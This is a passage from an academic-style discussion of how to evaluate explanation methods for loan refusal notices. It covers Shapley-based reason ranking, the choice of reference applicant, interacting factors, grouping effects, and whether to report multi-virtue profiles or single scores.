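Shanklin and colleagues prove that Nair and colleagues' procedure, which contains no explicit test of faithfulness, ranks notices of the same length exactly as one such test does. The test replaces various sets of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. A notice scores well if the log-odds tend to fall further when the set includes more of the factors the notice names. Shanklin and colleagues can therefore ask whether anything about refusal notices justifies that particular test.

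They conclude that the setting justifies some choices of reference. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with someone who barely qualified. One of the official examples makes this comparison, which also shows applicants how far they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a much more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each input.

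The difference can change the notice. In an invented example, every $10,000 of income below the reference adds 0.5 to the log-odds of refusal, and every late payment adds 0.4. The applicant earns $30,000 and has made two late payments. Compared with someone who just qualified with $40,000 and no late payments, income contributes 0.5 and late payments contribute 0.8. Compared with a favourable profile of $70,000 and no late payments, income contributes 2.0 and late payments still contribute 0.8. The main reason for refusal changes from late payments to income, although the applicant and the model are the same.

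The setting doesn't determine how to handle interacting factors. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) raise the log-odds by 4 only when both occur together. Past delinquency raises them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
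|---|---|---|
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

Baseline Shapley divides the joint effect equally, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's record was wrong, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

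Ranking factors by the right-hand column instead fails in a different case. Suppose the model adds 4 to the log-odds if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Improving only one of them changes nothing, so each factor gets 0 and the notice could omit both, whereas baseline Shapley would give each of them 2.

Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. Dividing up joint effects avoids counting the same effect twice, which supports the bank's procedure if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. The law doesn't define the term this way, and in some cases this reading conflicts with the aim of helping applicants. In the example, a notice listing four reasons would avoid the problem by covering all the factors, but real models usually have more factors than a notice can list.

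*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that Shapley contributions can add up exactly to the applicant's disadvantage without showing that the reference is appropriate or which item a notice should name. Grouping the inputs still leaves the choice of item open, because a large contribution from the revolving credit group could be due to high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

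The same paper notes that a group's contribution generally differs from the sum of its members' contributions. For instance, if three inputs add 6 to the log-odds only when all three are bad, each contributes 2. If the lender groups two of them, the group contributes 3, not 4, and the remaining input also contributes 3. A lender could therefore move a reason up or down the list by regrouping the inputs. It should report its grouping, its reference and its rule for interactions with the reasons, at least to anyone who audits the notices.

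### Objections to reporting profiles

A profile, meaning a separate score for each virtue, is harder to use than a single number. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed practitioners, and 23.5% said they hadn't known which method to choose. A table of virtues and weights might not have helped them much. The difficulty grows with the number of virtues. If two methods' scores on three virtues were unrelated, one method would beat the other on all three a quarter of the time. With the twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues list, one would beat the other on every property about once in 2,048 comparisons, so almost no methods could be ruled out this way.

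This is a good reason to score only the virtues that matter for the stated purpose, but a weaker reason to publish a single score. The lender's full analysis can be summarized in one sentence that a practitioner can use without reading the table: A is better if faithfulness should get more than about five eighths of the weight, and B is better otherwise. A single score would be shorter, but useful only to people who share the weights behind it.

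Another objection is that profiles let developers choose which virtue to emphasise after seeing the results. The developer of A can advertise its faithfulness, the developer of B its balance and the developer of D its simplicity. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier researchers' warning that ambiguity in explanations lets companies select ones that are hard to contest. A single score doesn't remove this freedom, because developers can choose the weights after seeing the results, which readers may find harder to notice.

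The obvious remedy is for the lender to publish the purpose, the claim, the tests, the minimum requirements, the ends of each scale, and either the weights or a range for them before measuring anything. Kenny and colleagues similarly advise researchers to decide beforehand how small a difference must be to count as practical equivalence, and to allow for repeated checks and multiple comparisons. Otherwise someone could keep collecting data until a favourite method came out ahead.

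A range is often easier to defend than an exact weight, and it may be enough to decide the comparison. If the lender commits to giving faithfulness between 45% and 60% of the weight, with the rest split equally, B wins at every weight in that range. If it commits to between 55% and 70%, the winner depends on the exact weight, and the lender has to report that the comparison is undecided.

Committing to weights in advance prevents people from adjusting them to fit the results, but it doesn't make the weights right. A developer who knows from earlier tests that A is unusually faithful can commit to a weight of 0.65 on faithfulness and win honestly. It would be better for the weights to be set by the people who use the explanations, or at least by someone with no stake in the outcome. Advance plans can also be wrong. The lender might discover during testing that applicants mostly use the notices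 to find errors in their records, a use it hadn't considered. It should then be free to change the plan, provided it publishes the results under both versions.

Finally, the lender must still choose between A and B, because it can send only one kind of notice. But the procedure has narrowed the question to whether 0.15 more faithfulness is worth 0.40 less simplicity and 0.10 less robustness for people who have just been refused a loan.

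Subhash and colleagues suggest first checking the properties that a computer can measure, to identify promising methods before running more expensive studies with people. Here these checks have reduced four methods to two, A and B. The lender could give A's explanations to some refused applicants and B's to others, and count how many in each group can then work out which changes would get them approved. If that is all the notices are for, the lender can use the result to choose between A and B and no longer needs the weights.

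If the notices also have to satisfy a regulator, who may prefer A's extra detail, the lender could send B's explanation to the applicant and keep A's on file. If it can use only one, it has to put one group's needs before the other's. A test can inform that decision, but the lender shouldn't claim that the test measured whose needs should come first.
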